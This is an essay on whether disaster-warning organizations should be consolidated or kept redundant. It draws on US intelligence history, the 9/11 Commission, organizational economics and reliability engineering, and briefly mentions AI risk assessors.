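# One Warning Body or Several: Centralization and Redundancy in Organizations That Warn of Disaster

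## What warning organizations do and how they can be arranged

A warning organization's job is to detect signs of a coming disaster and tell those who can act. The best-known ones belong to governments and watch for military attack. In the United States they grew out of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. According to *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), the attack led American officials to treat warning as a discipline of its own, so that nothing would surprise the country's leaders that badly again. People have disagreed ever since about whether one organization should do the job or several. They now disagree about advanced AI too, where some people want a single lead body, while several assessors (public or private organizations that test AI models or judge the risks they pose) already work side by side.

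*(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) points out that American intelligence agencies have used the word "warning" inconsistently over the years. One official directive used the word for everything the agencies do to keep the president and the armed forces from being surprised. The Defense Department uses it more narrowly, for a message to a decision maker about a threat. An agency can do the work well for years and still never get the message across, so it helps to look at each step of the process separately.

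### From the first sign to a decision

Suppose an army is preparing to invade a neighboring country. To be ready, the neighbor needs someone to collect the signs, such as trains carrying tanks or reservists reporting for duty, and someone to judge what they mean. Someone must then tell a person with authority, who must decide to act. Proctor reports that CIA analysts have described this sequence as a "fragile chain of warning" because a break at any step can undo the rest.

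Collection can fail because nobody is looking, but also because it brings in too much. In *Intelligence Failure and Terrorism*, a 1988 article on the bombing of the US Marines in Beirut, the political scientist Glenn Hastedt notes that the Americans had plenty of signals before Pearl Harbor, but too many were irrelevant. Sometimes there is little to collect because the other side has not yet decided what to do, and by the time it decides, the defenders may have no time left.

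Judgment fails when a wrong assumption makes good evidence look innocent. In 1973 the Israelis assumed that Egypt would not attack until it could control the air over the battlefield. Stalin assumed that Hitler would send an ultimatum first. In both cases, according to Hastedt, observers saw the military build-up but misread it.

A warning can reach decision-makers without persuading them. Henry Kissinger, when he was national security adviser, reputedly replied to such warnings, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." In *Implementing Change*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2011) retells a case from outside intelligence, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol tried to stop it because they feared that cold would damage the seals in the booster rockets. They were right, but they failed to persuade NASA's managers,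 who expected quantitative analysis. The engineers had qualitative impressions from earlier flights, and the two sides were talking in a three-way teleconference without pictures.

Even a leader who believes a warning may do nothing, out of political paralysis or for fear of making a dangerous situation worse. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal therefore wanted to reserve the term "intelligence failure" for failures to collect information, judge it correctly or pass it on. Hastedt reports that Lowenthal examined ten surprises and counted only Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war as failures in that sense. One scholar's judgment of ten cases is limited evidence. But if the proportion is roughly typical, reorganizing the agencies can prevent only a minority of surprises, unless it also changes whether leaders heed warnings. An essay from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center draws the related conclusion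 that the government as a whole, not just its intelligence agencies, should be responsible for strategic warning.

Warning organizations can make two kinds of error. An organization misses a warning when it fails to report a coming disaster in time. By this definition, a president who ignores a timely warning can still be surprised by the disaster, but the organization has not missed a warning. An organization raises a false alarm when it warns of a disaster that was not coming. False alarms are hard to count because a warning of an attack can be correct when the agency gives it even if no attack follows. The attacker may have changed plans, and may well have done so because the defenders took the warning seriously.

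An agency that warns on thin evidence will raise more false alarms, but if it waits for certainty, it will warn too late. Reginald Jones, who ran scientific intelligence in Britain during the Second World War, said that intelligence must "bark at the right time." Some writers think leaders forgive a false alarm much more readily than a failure to warn in time. Others answer that repeated false alarms dull everyone's reactions to later warnings.

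### Three choices that look like one

The way an organization is arranged can determine whether it issues a warning, even when everyone inside does their job perfectly. Zegart illustrates this with an example from the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond. An intelligence director has three bureaus, each with three desks watching terrorist groups. A bureau reports concern if at least two of its desks report concern, and the director warns the president if at least two bureaus report concern. This is a combining rule, meaning a rule that turns several reports into one decision about whether to warn.

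When five of the nine desks are worried, whether the president gets a warning can depend on how the desks are grouped, even if the evidence and the rule stay the same. If each bureau covers a region, the bureau for region A has three worried desks, and those for regions B and C have one each. Only one bureau reports, so the president hears nothing. If the same desks are grouped by type of terrorist group, the bureau for groups tied to al Qaeda and the bureau for groups tied to Iran have two worried desks each. Both bureaus report, and the president gets a warning.

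The arrangement of warning organizations matters, but "centralize or not" is a poor way to describe the choice. *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2013), a study of government agencies in general by two American law professors, separates three questions that reformers tend to treat as one.

One is how far authority is centralized or dispersed. A single agency may hold it, or it may lie with many.

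Warning organizations can also differ in whether their tasks overlap or stay distinct. Under Camacho and Glicksman's strict test, two agencies overlap only if they share both a subject and a function. An agency that photographs missile sites and one that interprets the photographs share a subject but not a function, so they do not overlap.

Finally, the agencies may coordinate or work independently. Coordination can be as limited as sending each other notices, or it can require agencies to consult each other or even let one veto another's decision.

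*How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, a 2019 article by the same two authors in The Regulatory Review, describes how American law lets California set stricter limits on car emissions than the federal ones if the federal environmental agency approves. Authority is dispersed and the tasks overlap, but the two governments still coordinate through the approval.

In warning, consolidation means merging the work into one organization or putting it under one head. Coordination means that separate organizations share information or align their work. A lead body collects what the other organizations know and is responsible for the overall judgment, and it can exist without a merger. The CIA's *Monitoring of War Indicators* describes something close to a lead body during the Cold War, a Watch Committee of senior officers from the major intelligence agencies, which remained separate.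 The CIA's second-in-command chaired the committee, which had a permanent staff of 25 and met weekly in quiet times and perhaps daily in a crisis.

Confusing these choices does harm. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress folded many agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security. Camacho and Glicksman note that some critics later found coordination was in some instances better between agencies than inside the department. Putting people under one head does not ensure that they talk to each other. In *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) make the same criticism of the 2004 reform, which created a Director of National Intelligence over all the US intelligence agencies. They argue that the FBI and the CIA had failed to coordinate by not sharing what they knew, and that Congress responded with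 centralization instead.

Their more useful advice is to choose between centralization and redundancy separately for each function. Agencies can pool raw information to avoid gathering it twice, but analyze it separately to guard against groupthink. They read the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as an attempt by Congress at such a mix, because it required agencies to share information and encouraged them to compete in interpreting it.

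### Parts of a task, or several copies of it

Most of the argument depends on what each organization can do alone. Fragmentation means that several organizations each hold only part of the evidence or the task, and none holds the whole. Duplication means that two or more organizations each do the same whole task. Overlap, used here more loosely than lawyers use it, falls between the two. It means that organizations with different main tasks do some of the same work, so one can partly stand in for another. Redundancy covers both duplication and overlap, and means having more capacity than the task would need if nothing ever failed.

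In the earlier example of the invading army, the neighbor could have three agencies. An invasion would produce three signs: a change in the army's radio traffic, tanks on the railways, and canceled leave for officers. Any one of these could mean an exercise, but all three together mean war.

In one arrangement of three agencies, the first monitors radio traffic, the second photographs the railways and the third runs informants among the officers. In the other, every agency does all of this and reaches its own conclusion, and any one of them may warn the government. Suppose that each agency detects what it is looking for nine times in ten, that it wrongly sees danger in one peaceful year out of twenty, and that the agencies' errors are independent.

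| | Each agency holds one part | Each agency does the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| What a warning requires | All three catch their sign, and someone joins the signs together | Any one agency recognizes the attack |
| Chance of missing a real attack | About 27 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a false alarm in a peaceful year | About 1 in 8,000 | About 1 in 7 |
| Chance of a miss with a fourth agency | About 34 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

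Three agencies watching the same foreign army may split the task of warning or each do all of it, and their organization chart looks the same either way. Fragmented agencies, which split the task, miss attacks, while redundant agencies, which each do all of it, raise false alarms. Pooling the evidence or merging the agencies helps when they are fragmented, but merging redundant agencies removes two backups. Adding a fourth agency makes the fragmented arrangement worse if the new agency takes over a quarter of the task. If it repeats the whole task alongside redundant agencies, it reduces missed attacks further but raises still more false alarms.

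The figures are too optimistic for both versions. Those for the fragmented agencies hold only if somebody puts the signs together. If nobody has that job, the country misses the attack every time. The figures for the redundant agencies hold only if their mistakes are unrelated. If all three rely on one bad informant, or share one wrong assumption about the enemy, they can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In the worst case, three such agencies are no better than one, and the chance of a miss rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

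Fragmentation is easy to find in practice, even within a single organization. Zegart describes how, within seven weeks in the summer of 2001, three FBI field offices each came upon a piece of the September 11 plot. An agent in Phoenix wrote a memo saying that Osama bin Laden might be sending terrorists to American flight schools. Agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who wanted to fly 747s. The New York office began looking for two men who later helped hijack one of the planes. The bureau had 56 largely autonomous field offices, and none of the agents on these cases knew about the others, even though they all worked under one director.

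Official American usage blurs the distinction between fragmentation and redundancy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress and looks for waste, so its *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) puts all three on one continuum, on the ground that fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication. GAO accepts that several agencies in one field may be appropriate. But an auditor using that continuum will treat a fragmented country and a redundant one as milder and stronger cases of the same thing, although they differ in kind for the purpose of warning.

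### Three positions and a recurring swing

Advocates of consolidation want to put warning under a single head so that someone sees all the parts. The best-known advocate is the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks. Advocates of duplication, following the political scientist Martin Landau, want several bodies that can each do the job, because a system with backups can be more reliable than any of its parts. The political scientist Richard Betts holds a third view, that some warnings will fail under any structure and that governments should prepare for those failures.

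The United States has not settled on any of these arrangements. Hastedt saw a regular pattern in the reforms up to the 1980s, in which a president centralizes and then rivalry between agencies and the wish to hear every competing view gradually weaken the reform. Much of the dispute was over the national estimates, the formal forecasts that all the agencies contribute to. From 1950 an Office of National Estimates drafted them, and its analysts took collective responsibility. Critics found the office inbred. President Nixon replaced it with national intelligence officers who each answered for their own estimates. The office's defenders objected that a lone officer would bend to pressure and supply "intelligence to please." President Carter placed the officers under a deputy at the CIA and gave them a council for collective support, and President Reagan moved them again.

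Responsibility for warning has moved around in the same way. The United States once had a national intelligence officer who dealt only with warning, but it abolished the post. According to Proctor's summary, the historians of warning John Gentry and Joseph Gordon complain that the country has since relied on the idea that every analyst is a warning analyst.

The 2004 reform pushed strongly toward centralization but stopped partway. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the new director got only partial authority over the Defense Department's intelligence units and budgets. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, had argued that centralization meant nothing without control of the 80 percent of intelligence spending that went to the Pentagon. The Heritage Foundation's *Reforming Intelligence* later listed a powerless director and a bloated bureaucracy among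 the system's problems, and asked whether it was too centralized or not centralized enough.

This history is poor evidence for any one structure, since each reform was a response to complaints about the last and nobody could run the alternatives side by side. Hastedt took the persistent dissatisfaction as a sign that reorganizing, at least as presidents had done it, did not make surprises less frequent. Hammond, whom Zegart quotes, suspects that people may keep reorganizing because they think, rightly or wrongly, that structure is easier to fix than the other problems.

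## The case for one lead warning body

In *How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganizing the government in its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission wrote that nobody had been firmly in charge in any of the cases it examined. No official could draw intelligence from every agency, assign tasks, track progress and quickly take an obstacle to someone with the power to remove it. Much of the public discussion after September 11, 2001, was about "connecting the dots," the idea that the government had held the clues it needed and failed to put them together, but the Commission thought this described only the symptoms.

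### Who is in charge

The Commission distinguished cooperation from joint action. When agencies cooperate, one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help. When they act jointly, their staff study the case together from the start and may define the problem differently. The Commission regularly asked witnesses at its hearings who the quarterback was, meaning who assigned the other agencies their roles. It also quoted an old remark about Pearl Harbor that one ingredient of surprise is "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost."

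One of the Commission's examples was Nawaf al Hazmi, who later helped hijack one of the planes. In January 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify him. It had not distributed the information, and no other agency asked for it, though they could have had it on request. The agencies shared secrets with people who could show a "need to know," a rule that works only if someone can tell in advance who will need which information.

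Gordon Lederman, in *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, defended the Commission's plan and explained why the rule had broken down. He compared hunting terrorist groups to assembling a jigsaw puzzle. A piece may look meaningless until someone lays it beside seemingly unrelated pieces, so the agency holding it cannot know who needs it. This mattered less during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union was a slow and bureaucratic opponent, and each American agency could study its own part of the Soviet forces and send the others a finished report.

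Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, listed 11 opportunities that the CIA missed before the September 11 attacks and 12 that the FBI missed. It is hard to attribute 23 missed opportunities to one unlucky mistake, although they are easier to identify once everyone knows which clues mattered.

The Commission also argued that the country did not have enough experts to staff several teams. By 2004, four units were analyzing terrorism, at the CIA, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and a new interagency center, and the FBI was building up its own analysis. All of them needed the same few experienced analysts and linguists, and they made extra demands on the same collectors, such as the NSA. This is a serious objection to redundancy, because the earlier comparison of three agencies that each do the whole task assumed that each would be as good as a single agency. If a country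 has only enough experts for one good team, dividing them among three agencies produces three weaker teams.

Leaders also suffer when nobody is responsible for the overall judgment. After the attacks, officials were so afraid of holding something back that they passed on nearly every reported threat, however doubtful, even to the president. The White House's national security staff had grown by half and still spent its days sifting threats and coordinating everyday operations. When several units report separately and disagree, that staff or the president has to decide which is right.

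Lederman saw a precedent in the armed forces. Before 1986 the heads of the military services advised the president together, and their advice was often limited to what they could all agree on. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of that year made one officer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the principal military adviser. It gave regional and other joint commanders more control over the forces the services supplied. It also required officers to work outside their own service before becoming generals or admirals.

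The Commission wanted something similar for intelligence. It mainly proposed a National Intelligence Director over all the agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center to act as the lead body on terrorism. The existing head of the agencies, the Director of Central Intelligence, was supposed to run the CIA, manage all the other agencies and be the president's chief analyst. That was too much for one person, and outside the CIA the director had little power over budgets or senior appointments. The new director would have a staff of several hundred, control the money and set common standards, but the agencies would mostly stay in their own departments instead of being fully merged.

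In the Commission's example of how the center might handle a case, the NSA learns that a suspected terrorist is traveling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The center's own staff, including experts from the NSA, would work out the suspect's identity and possible next destinations. The center would then give the CIA tasks abroad, ask Homeland Security to watch the borders and bring in the FBI. The agencies would carry out the work, but the center would have to track the case and turn the results into a warning. The Commission admitted that giving one center so much authority might concentrate too much power.

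### Three clues in three agencies

A small example shows why scattered clues are damaging. A warning needs three clues, and three agencies hold one each. An analyst at one agency needs the other two clues. If each reaches the analyst independently with probability 0.6, the analyst has all three clues 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If the agencies merge into one body and each missing clue reaches the analyst with probability 0.9, that figure rises to 81 percent, although nobody has collected anything new or become better at analysis.

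Adding a fourth agency that holds none of the clues leaves the figure at 36 percent, because the analyst still needs the same two. Poor sharing does even more damage when a warning depends on more clues, each held by a different agency:

| Clues needed | Complete picture if each missing clue arrives with probability 0.6 | Complete picture if each arrives with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
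| 3 | 36% | 81% |
| 5 | 13% | 66% |

The low figure for sharing between agencies is plausible. *Why intelligence sharing can't always make us safer* (Sims and Gallucci, 2010) compares the process to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line and predictably drop or garble parts of it. But messages also pass from person to person inside a single organization, and parts can be lost there too. The FBI's field offices held pieces of the September 11 plot under a single director and did not put them together. A merger helps only if clues move better inside the merged body than they did between the agencies.

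The example also assumes that only one analyst is looking for the whole plot. Suppose instead that all three agencies have someone looking for it, and that any of them can give the warning. If every handover succeeds or fails independently, at least one analyst gets all three clues about 74 percent of the time. If an agency that withholds its clue withholds it from everyone, the figure is about 65 percent. Both figures are below 81 percent, but much closer to it than 36 percent is. However, every agency then needs people who can recognize the whole plot, and the Commission thought such people were in short supply.

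### What a single head costs

A body that has all the clues can still misread them. In *Intelligence Failures* (2005), the economist Luis Garicano and the judge Richard Posner used organizational economics to examine the reforms. They looked at the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks together with the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which was closer to a false alarm.

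Garicano and Posner agree with supporters of consolidation that poor information sharing contributed to the failure to anticipate the attacks, and that centralizing improves sharing. But they argue that it also increases herding, in which people follow one another's judgments and give too little weight to their own evidence. Three analysts in separate agencies who doubt a report may each write the doubt down. In a single office, two of them may hear the senior analyst's opinion first and keep quiet. Judging how far separate agencies avoid this problem requires the evidence on shared errors, but the danger of merging them is clear enough.

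Garicano and Posner also think the FBI performed poorly because it combined incompatible missions. That complicates the argument for consolidation. If catching criminals and gathering intelligence interfere with each other inside one bureau, putting more missions under one head could make the problem worse.

In *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) attributed the FBI's difficulty to its agents' incentives to work alone. The bureau promoted agents for success, which it could measure by counting arrests and convictions. Helping other offices find a pattern added much less to an agent's measurable record. Letting agents run their own cases had worked well against ordinary crime, but Garicano and Rayo argue that using this approach against terrorism was crucial to the failure before September 11.

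In a simple model of when a boss should step in, two agents can work either separately or on a joint task. Each separate task is worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The joint task is worth V and fails unless both agents take part. The agents know what their separate tasks are worth, but the boss knows only V.

- If the boss always orders joint work, the output is V.
- If the agents choose for themselves and split the proceeds of joint work equally, they work together only when half of V is at least as much as either could produce alone. Average output is then 1 + V³/8.

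Agents left alone cooperate too rarely, while a boss who orders cooperation forces it too often and loses good work that only the agents knew about. When V, the value of joint work, is below 2, the boss does better by giving the order only if V exceeds √5 − 1, or about 1.24. The separate tasks are worth 1 in total on average, so joint work must be worth about a quarter more than that to justify the order.

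Stopping one large attack may be worth more than solving many ordinary cases, which supports consolidation. But in most weeks there is no such plot to find, and every agent a lead body assigns to the search is unavailable to follow local leads. Garicano and Rayo caution that they use real failures as parables, and that hindsight can make bad luck look like bad design.

Posner was harsher in his 2005 book *Preventing Surprise Attacks*. According to the Hoover Institution's description, he argued that the Commission had exaggerated the benefits of centralizing control and neglected the scholarship on surprise attacks. A CIA review of his book *Uncertain Shield* quotes his view that "most intelligence failures are not failures of organization." He also objected to adding a layer of management above the agencies because, as OODA Loop's *Via AEI* relays the argument, an extra layer delays, loses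 or distorts information on its way up.

If each missing clue in the three-clue example had to pass through one more desk, and that desk lost one clue in ten, each clue would arrive with probability 0.81. The chance that the analyst has all three clues would fall from 81 percent to about 66 percent. A lead body that adds a layer without removing another can therefore lose much of its advantage.

### When separate agencies can coordinate

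Agencies that depend more on one another do not necessarily have a greater need for a common boss. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) showed this with a mathematical model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* The model is about a company, but Kellogg Insight's 2008 summary of their work opens with the dispute over a director of national intelligence.

The company has two divisions, and each manager knows the local conditions in only one of them. Each division needs a decision that suits its own conditions but also fits with the other division's decision. Division 1 loses

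(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where θ₁ is its local conditions, d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions, and δ measures how much coordination matters. The first term is the cost of a decision that does not suit local conditions, and the second is the cost of two decisions that do not fit together. Division 2's loss has the same form.

Each manager gives their own division a weight λ and the other division 1 − λ, so a manager with λ = 0.5 is impartial and one with λ = 1 cares only about their own division. Under centralization, both managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions in the interest of the whole company. Under decentralization, the managers talk to each other and then each makes one decision. In both cases, nobody can verify what a manager claims about local conditions.

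Managers exaggerate whether they report to headquarters or talk to each other. A manager who reports to headquarters expects it to impose a compromise, and so describes local conditions as more unusual than they are. This exaggeration grows as coordination becomes more important, because headquarters will insist more on a compromise. Managers who talk to each other need to exaggerate less as coordination becomes more important, because each has a better reason to listen to the other.

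In the model, the difference shrinks quickly as δ rises. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, a manager wants headquarters to believe that local conditions are about 13 percent more extreme than they are, and wants the other manager to believe they are 26 percent more extreme. When δ is 10, the figures are 19 percent and 21 percent, so headquarters hears only slightly more accurate reports than the managers give each other. Unlike headquarters, each manager also knows one division's conditions exactly.

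As a result, decentralization is better if managers favor their own divisions only moderately, however much coordination matters. The exact limit is λ = 17/28, or about 0.61, where a manager cares roughly one and a half times as much about their own division's profits as about the other's. Centralization is better only when managers are more biased than this and coordination matters enough. But *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) later found that a centralized company can sometimes respond better to local conditions even when the managers know more about them and have almost no conflict of interest.

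The model is about matching two business decisions, whereas a warning is a judgment about evidence, so the model is not a direct guide to the right structure for intelligence. The closest parallel is an agency's decision about what to collect and whom to help. Consolidators can accept the model's result and argue that American agencies were the kind of organization that needs a common head, because they depended heavily on one another and strongly favored their own work. The Commission's account of their incentives supports this argument. Officials risked punishment for disclosing a secret, gained little by sharing one and faced no penalty for withholding it.

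But in the model, both arrangements would work equally well if the company could make its managers impartial, which suggests another remedy. The promotion rule in the Goldwater-Nichols Act took this approach by giving ambitious officers a reason to look beyond their own service. Lederman credits that rule in particular with a major change at the Defense Department. The act also strengthened the chairman and the joint commanders, however, so its success does not show how much a promotion rule could achieve without a stronger center.

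### Sharing without merging

Critics objected from the beginning that agencies can share information without having one boss. *Decentral Intelligence Agency* (2004), posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution within weeks of the Commission's report, called for a central store of information that anyone with something to contribute could use, whatever their rank, and argued that this did not require centralized decisions. It added that any reform had to deal with the errors over Iraq as well as those before September 11, which were a different problem.

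Camacho and Glicksman argue that Congress mistakenly centralized to fix a failure of coordination. They attribute the mistake to the fact that neither Congress nor the Commission clearly distinguished between gathering information, passing it on and analyzing it. Their advice to pool information but analyze it separately depends on that distinction.

The Commission itself proposed a way to share information widely without a merger. Each agency would keep its own database, but people in other agencies could search it. Report writers would separate the information from its secret source so that more people could read at least part of each report. Anyone who wanted more detail could ask, and the network would record the request. In the three-clue example, a network like this could raise the chance of each clue arriving from 0.6 to 0.9, the same gain as from the merger, without moving any analysts.

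The consolidators reply that the agencies had already had the chance to share information voluntarily but had not. In December 1998 George Tenet, then the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote in a memorandum that the country was at war with al Qaeda and that the agencies should spare no resources. According to Lederman, little happened, because the head of the NSA thought the memorandum did not apply to the NSA and the CIA thought it was meant for the other agencies.

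The memorandum is weaker evidence than it first appears. Lederman concedes there was little sign that Tenet pushed hard to carry it out, for example by calling in the agency heads and demanding action. A congressional inquiry described Tenet as "unwilling or unable" to do so, and Lederman thinks he was both. In Lederman's view, which nobody tested, a more forceful director would probably have failed too, because moving money or people out of another department's agency required that department's consent.

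The history of the Counterterrorist Center is better evidence for the consolidators. The government set it up to combine all the agencies' work on terrorism, which was the kind of coordination the critics wanted. It failed because no one could stop the CIA, its strongest member, from absorbing it. The proposed network would face a similar difficulty. Every agency would have to adopt compatible computer systems and secrecy rules, and Lederman argues that only a director who controlled their funds could make them do it.

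This reply justifies strong authority over sharing evidence. It is a much weaker justification for authority over the final judgment, and Lederman did not ask for full authority there. He expected a director to improve competitive analysis, in which several groups study the same evidence and challenge one another's conclusions, because every group would see more evidence. That is reasonable, although analysts who share all their evidence will also share any errors in it. He also expected a director accountable for the results to want that competition. That depends on the director, who may find it easier to defend one agreed answer than to explain to the president why the agencies disagree.

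## The case for duplication and overlap

Supporters of duplication think rival judgments should not depend on one director's willingness to hear them. Their argument goes back to a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, in which Martin Landau criticized treating all duplication in government as waste.

### A faulty rudder

Landau began with a flight he had taken as a passenger. Something went wrong, the crew followed emergency routines, and the plane landed safely. When Landau asked what had happened, the pilot gave a vague answer about the rudder. Landau then asked how he had managed to steer and land, and the pilot replied that the situation had been less serious than it seemed, because other features of the aircraft could make up for the rudder. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system," and that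 the same redundancy lets it adapt to trouble.

The pilot used parts that had other main jobs, which is overlap rather than duplication. Similarly, an agency that follows a foreign economy may notice a possible sign of a coming invasion, such as factories losing workers who are reservists.

Landau was arguing against what he called the "public administration rationalist," who thinks the best organization is made of units that fit together exactly. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a blog post that quotes him at length, finds the same ideal in the budgeting system that Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon in the 1960s. Officials were to list every weapons project, find where two services were building much the same thing, and choose one. A reader of the post disagreed, crediting McNamara with the three separate systems for delivering American nuclear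 weapons, a very expensive form of redundancy.

Landau complained that an organization without spares works only as long as every part does, and that it has no way to find its own errors. Someone with only one clock cannot tell from it that it is slow. If two clocks disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third gives a good idea of which one to reset. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the Pentagon, which was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch and learned that the price was too high only when SpaceX, a rival supplier, offered launches for under $100 million.

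Detecting errors matters even more in warning than in buying rockets. A shop hears about its mistakes from customers within days, but an organization that watches for an invasion may wait 30 years for one, and the quiet years look the same whether its analysts are good or bad. A second organization working on the same question lets the first compare judgments every week, though this will not reveal errors they both make.

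### Parts in series and in parallel

Engineers have two formulas for what Landau was describing. Parts are in series when the whole works only if all of them work. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* (2023) gives the example of a bicycle, which needs its wheels, its pedals and its handlebars. If the parts fail independently, and they work with probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance that the whole works is

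R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

A process that depends on every step succeeding can fail often even when each step is reliable. Acquisition Talk calculates that if a process has 100 steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time.

Parts are in parallel when one working part is enough. The whole then fails only if all the parts fail:

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

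The computer scientists van den Brand and Groote illustrate this with two support columns, either of which could carry the load alone. If each fails independently with a probability of 1 in 100,000, both fail with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. They add that software is different because it fails from mistakes in the code rather than from wear. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Similarly, analysts who learned the same wrong doctrine are likely to make the same mistakes.

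Suppose a warning body misses 20 percent of attacks. If three such bodies can each warn the government, and they err independently, the chance that all three miss an attack is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

| Number of bodies | Chance that all of them miss an attack | Attacks out of 1,000 that only the newest body catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 800 |
| 2 | 4% | 160 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 32 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6 |
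| 5 | 0.03% | 1 |

Landau thought this pattern made redundancy affordable. In the passage Acquisition Talk quotes, he writes that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability." Each new body cuts the remaining misses to a fifth. But each also catches only a fifth as many additional attacks as the one before it, so a fourth or fifth body is hard to justify unless a single miss would be a catastrophe.

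The formula also partly answers the 9/11 Commission's objection that the country had too few experts to staff several teams. Three independent bodies together miss fewer attacks than one body that misses 20 percent, as long as each of the three misses less than about 58 percent. If a government split its experts among three independent bodies and each missed half of all attacks, together they would miss only 12.5 percent. This doesn't hold if recognizing an attack takes a minimum of expertise that none of the smaller teams has, because then all three would miss nearly every attack. The calculation also leaves out the extra false alarms that three bodies would produce.

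A warning succeeds only if an agency collects the signs, judges them correctly and delivers the warning, and the president then accepts it. If each of these four steps works 90 percent of the time, the whole process works about 66 percent of the time with one agency. A second agency that repeats the first three steps independently raises the figure to 83 percent. The figure rises to 87 percent if each agency can also use what the other collects and pass on what the other concludes, so rival agencies also gain from sharing evidence. Adding more agencies cannot raise the figure above 90 percent, because every warning still depends on the same president accepting it.

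### What Landau took from von Neumann

In the parallel formula, one success is enough, and nobody has to work out which body is right. The mathematician John von Neumann faced a harder problem. STLE's *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems* recounts that he wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. A tube can wrongly signal yes as easily as no, so one yes is not enough. His basic idea was to feed the same information into several machines at once.

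He gave the theory in lectures at Caltech in 1952, and it reached print as von Neumann (1956), *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. The several machines vote, and the majority answer goes forward. But the device that counts the votes is unreliable too. If three independent inputs are each wrong with probability η, and the voting device gives the wrong result with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

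ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong. If each input is wrong 10 percent of the time and the device errs 1 percent of the time, the output is wrong 3.7 percent of the time. A vote among three such outputs lowers the error rate to 1.4 percent. Further rounds hardly help, because the last device still errs 1 percent of the time however good its inputs are.

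Von Neumann got around this by carrying each signal on a bundle of many lines, so that no single device determined the result. According to Leverentz and Thomas's (2018) lecture slides on the proof, a designer can push the chance of error toward zero with enough redundancy.

The proof assumes that each component has a constant probability of failure (Gács 1986), that failures are independent, and that the components are fairly good to begin with. If the device in the three-way vote errs more than one time in six, repeated voting degrades the signal until it is no better than a coin toss. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

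Voting on more than three inputs relaxes that limit, but it can take many more parts. *Reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), a blog post on the history of the problem, describes how the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann designed circuits that gradually improved a signal even though each part was right only 51 percent of the time. Even if the votes are counted perfectly, a majority of three such parts is right 51.5 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right about 74 percent of the time. If each part is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time. A government with five weak agencies would therefore do better to improve one or two of them than to add a sixth.

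Landau concluded that an organization can be more reliable than anyone in it, so a government does not need perfect officials. This holds for warning agencies too, but their failure rate is not constant. Unlike von Neumann's vacuum tubes, they face deception. An agency is more likely to miss an attack when an enemy sets out to deceive it, and a competent enemy will try to deceive all the agencies together.

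### Buses, trains and error checkers

In *Redundancy in Public Transit*, Bendor (1980) tested Landau's idea on public transportation in three American cities. The study became his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. Bendor predicted that service would be more reliable where operators overlapped, and that planners would search harder for alternatives if they competed.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, one agency ran buses and another ran rapid trains. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the train agency had mechanical trouble and labor disputes. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, a failure at one did not impair the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone. In Washington, D.C., a single agency ran both. It did better than Bendor expected, largely because its technical design was conservative, but its managers gave too little support and attention to the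 old and ailing bus system.

Supporters of consolidation can fairly cite Washington as proof that good engineering can also make a service reliable, but nobody knows how to design an intelligence agency as conservatively as a railway. The neglect of Washington's buses is more relevant to warning, because the managers of a merged warning body may similarly neglect a danger that has been quiet for years in favor of a more fashionable one.

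The Bay Area case supports one premise of the argument for duplication, that organizations with separate staff and equipment can fail at different times. It is weaker evidence on whether a backup would help in warning. Passengers who see that a bus has not come can walk to the station, but a government cannot tell that a warning has failed to arrive, so it does not know to turn to a second agency. Both agencies therefore have to watch all the time, which costs more than keeping one in reserve.

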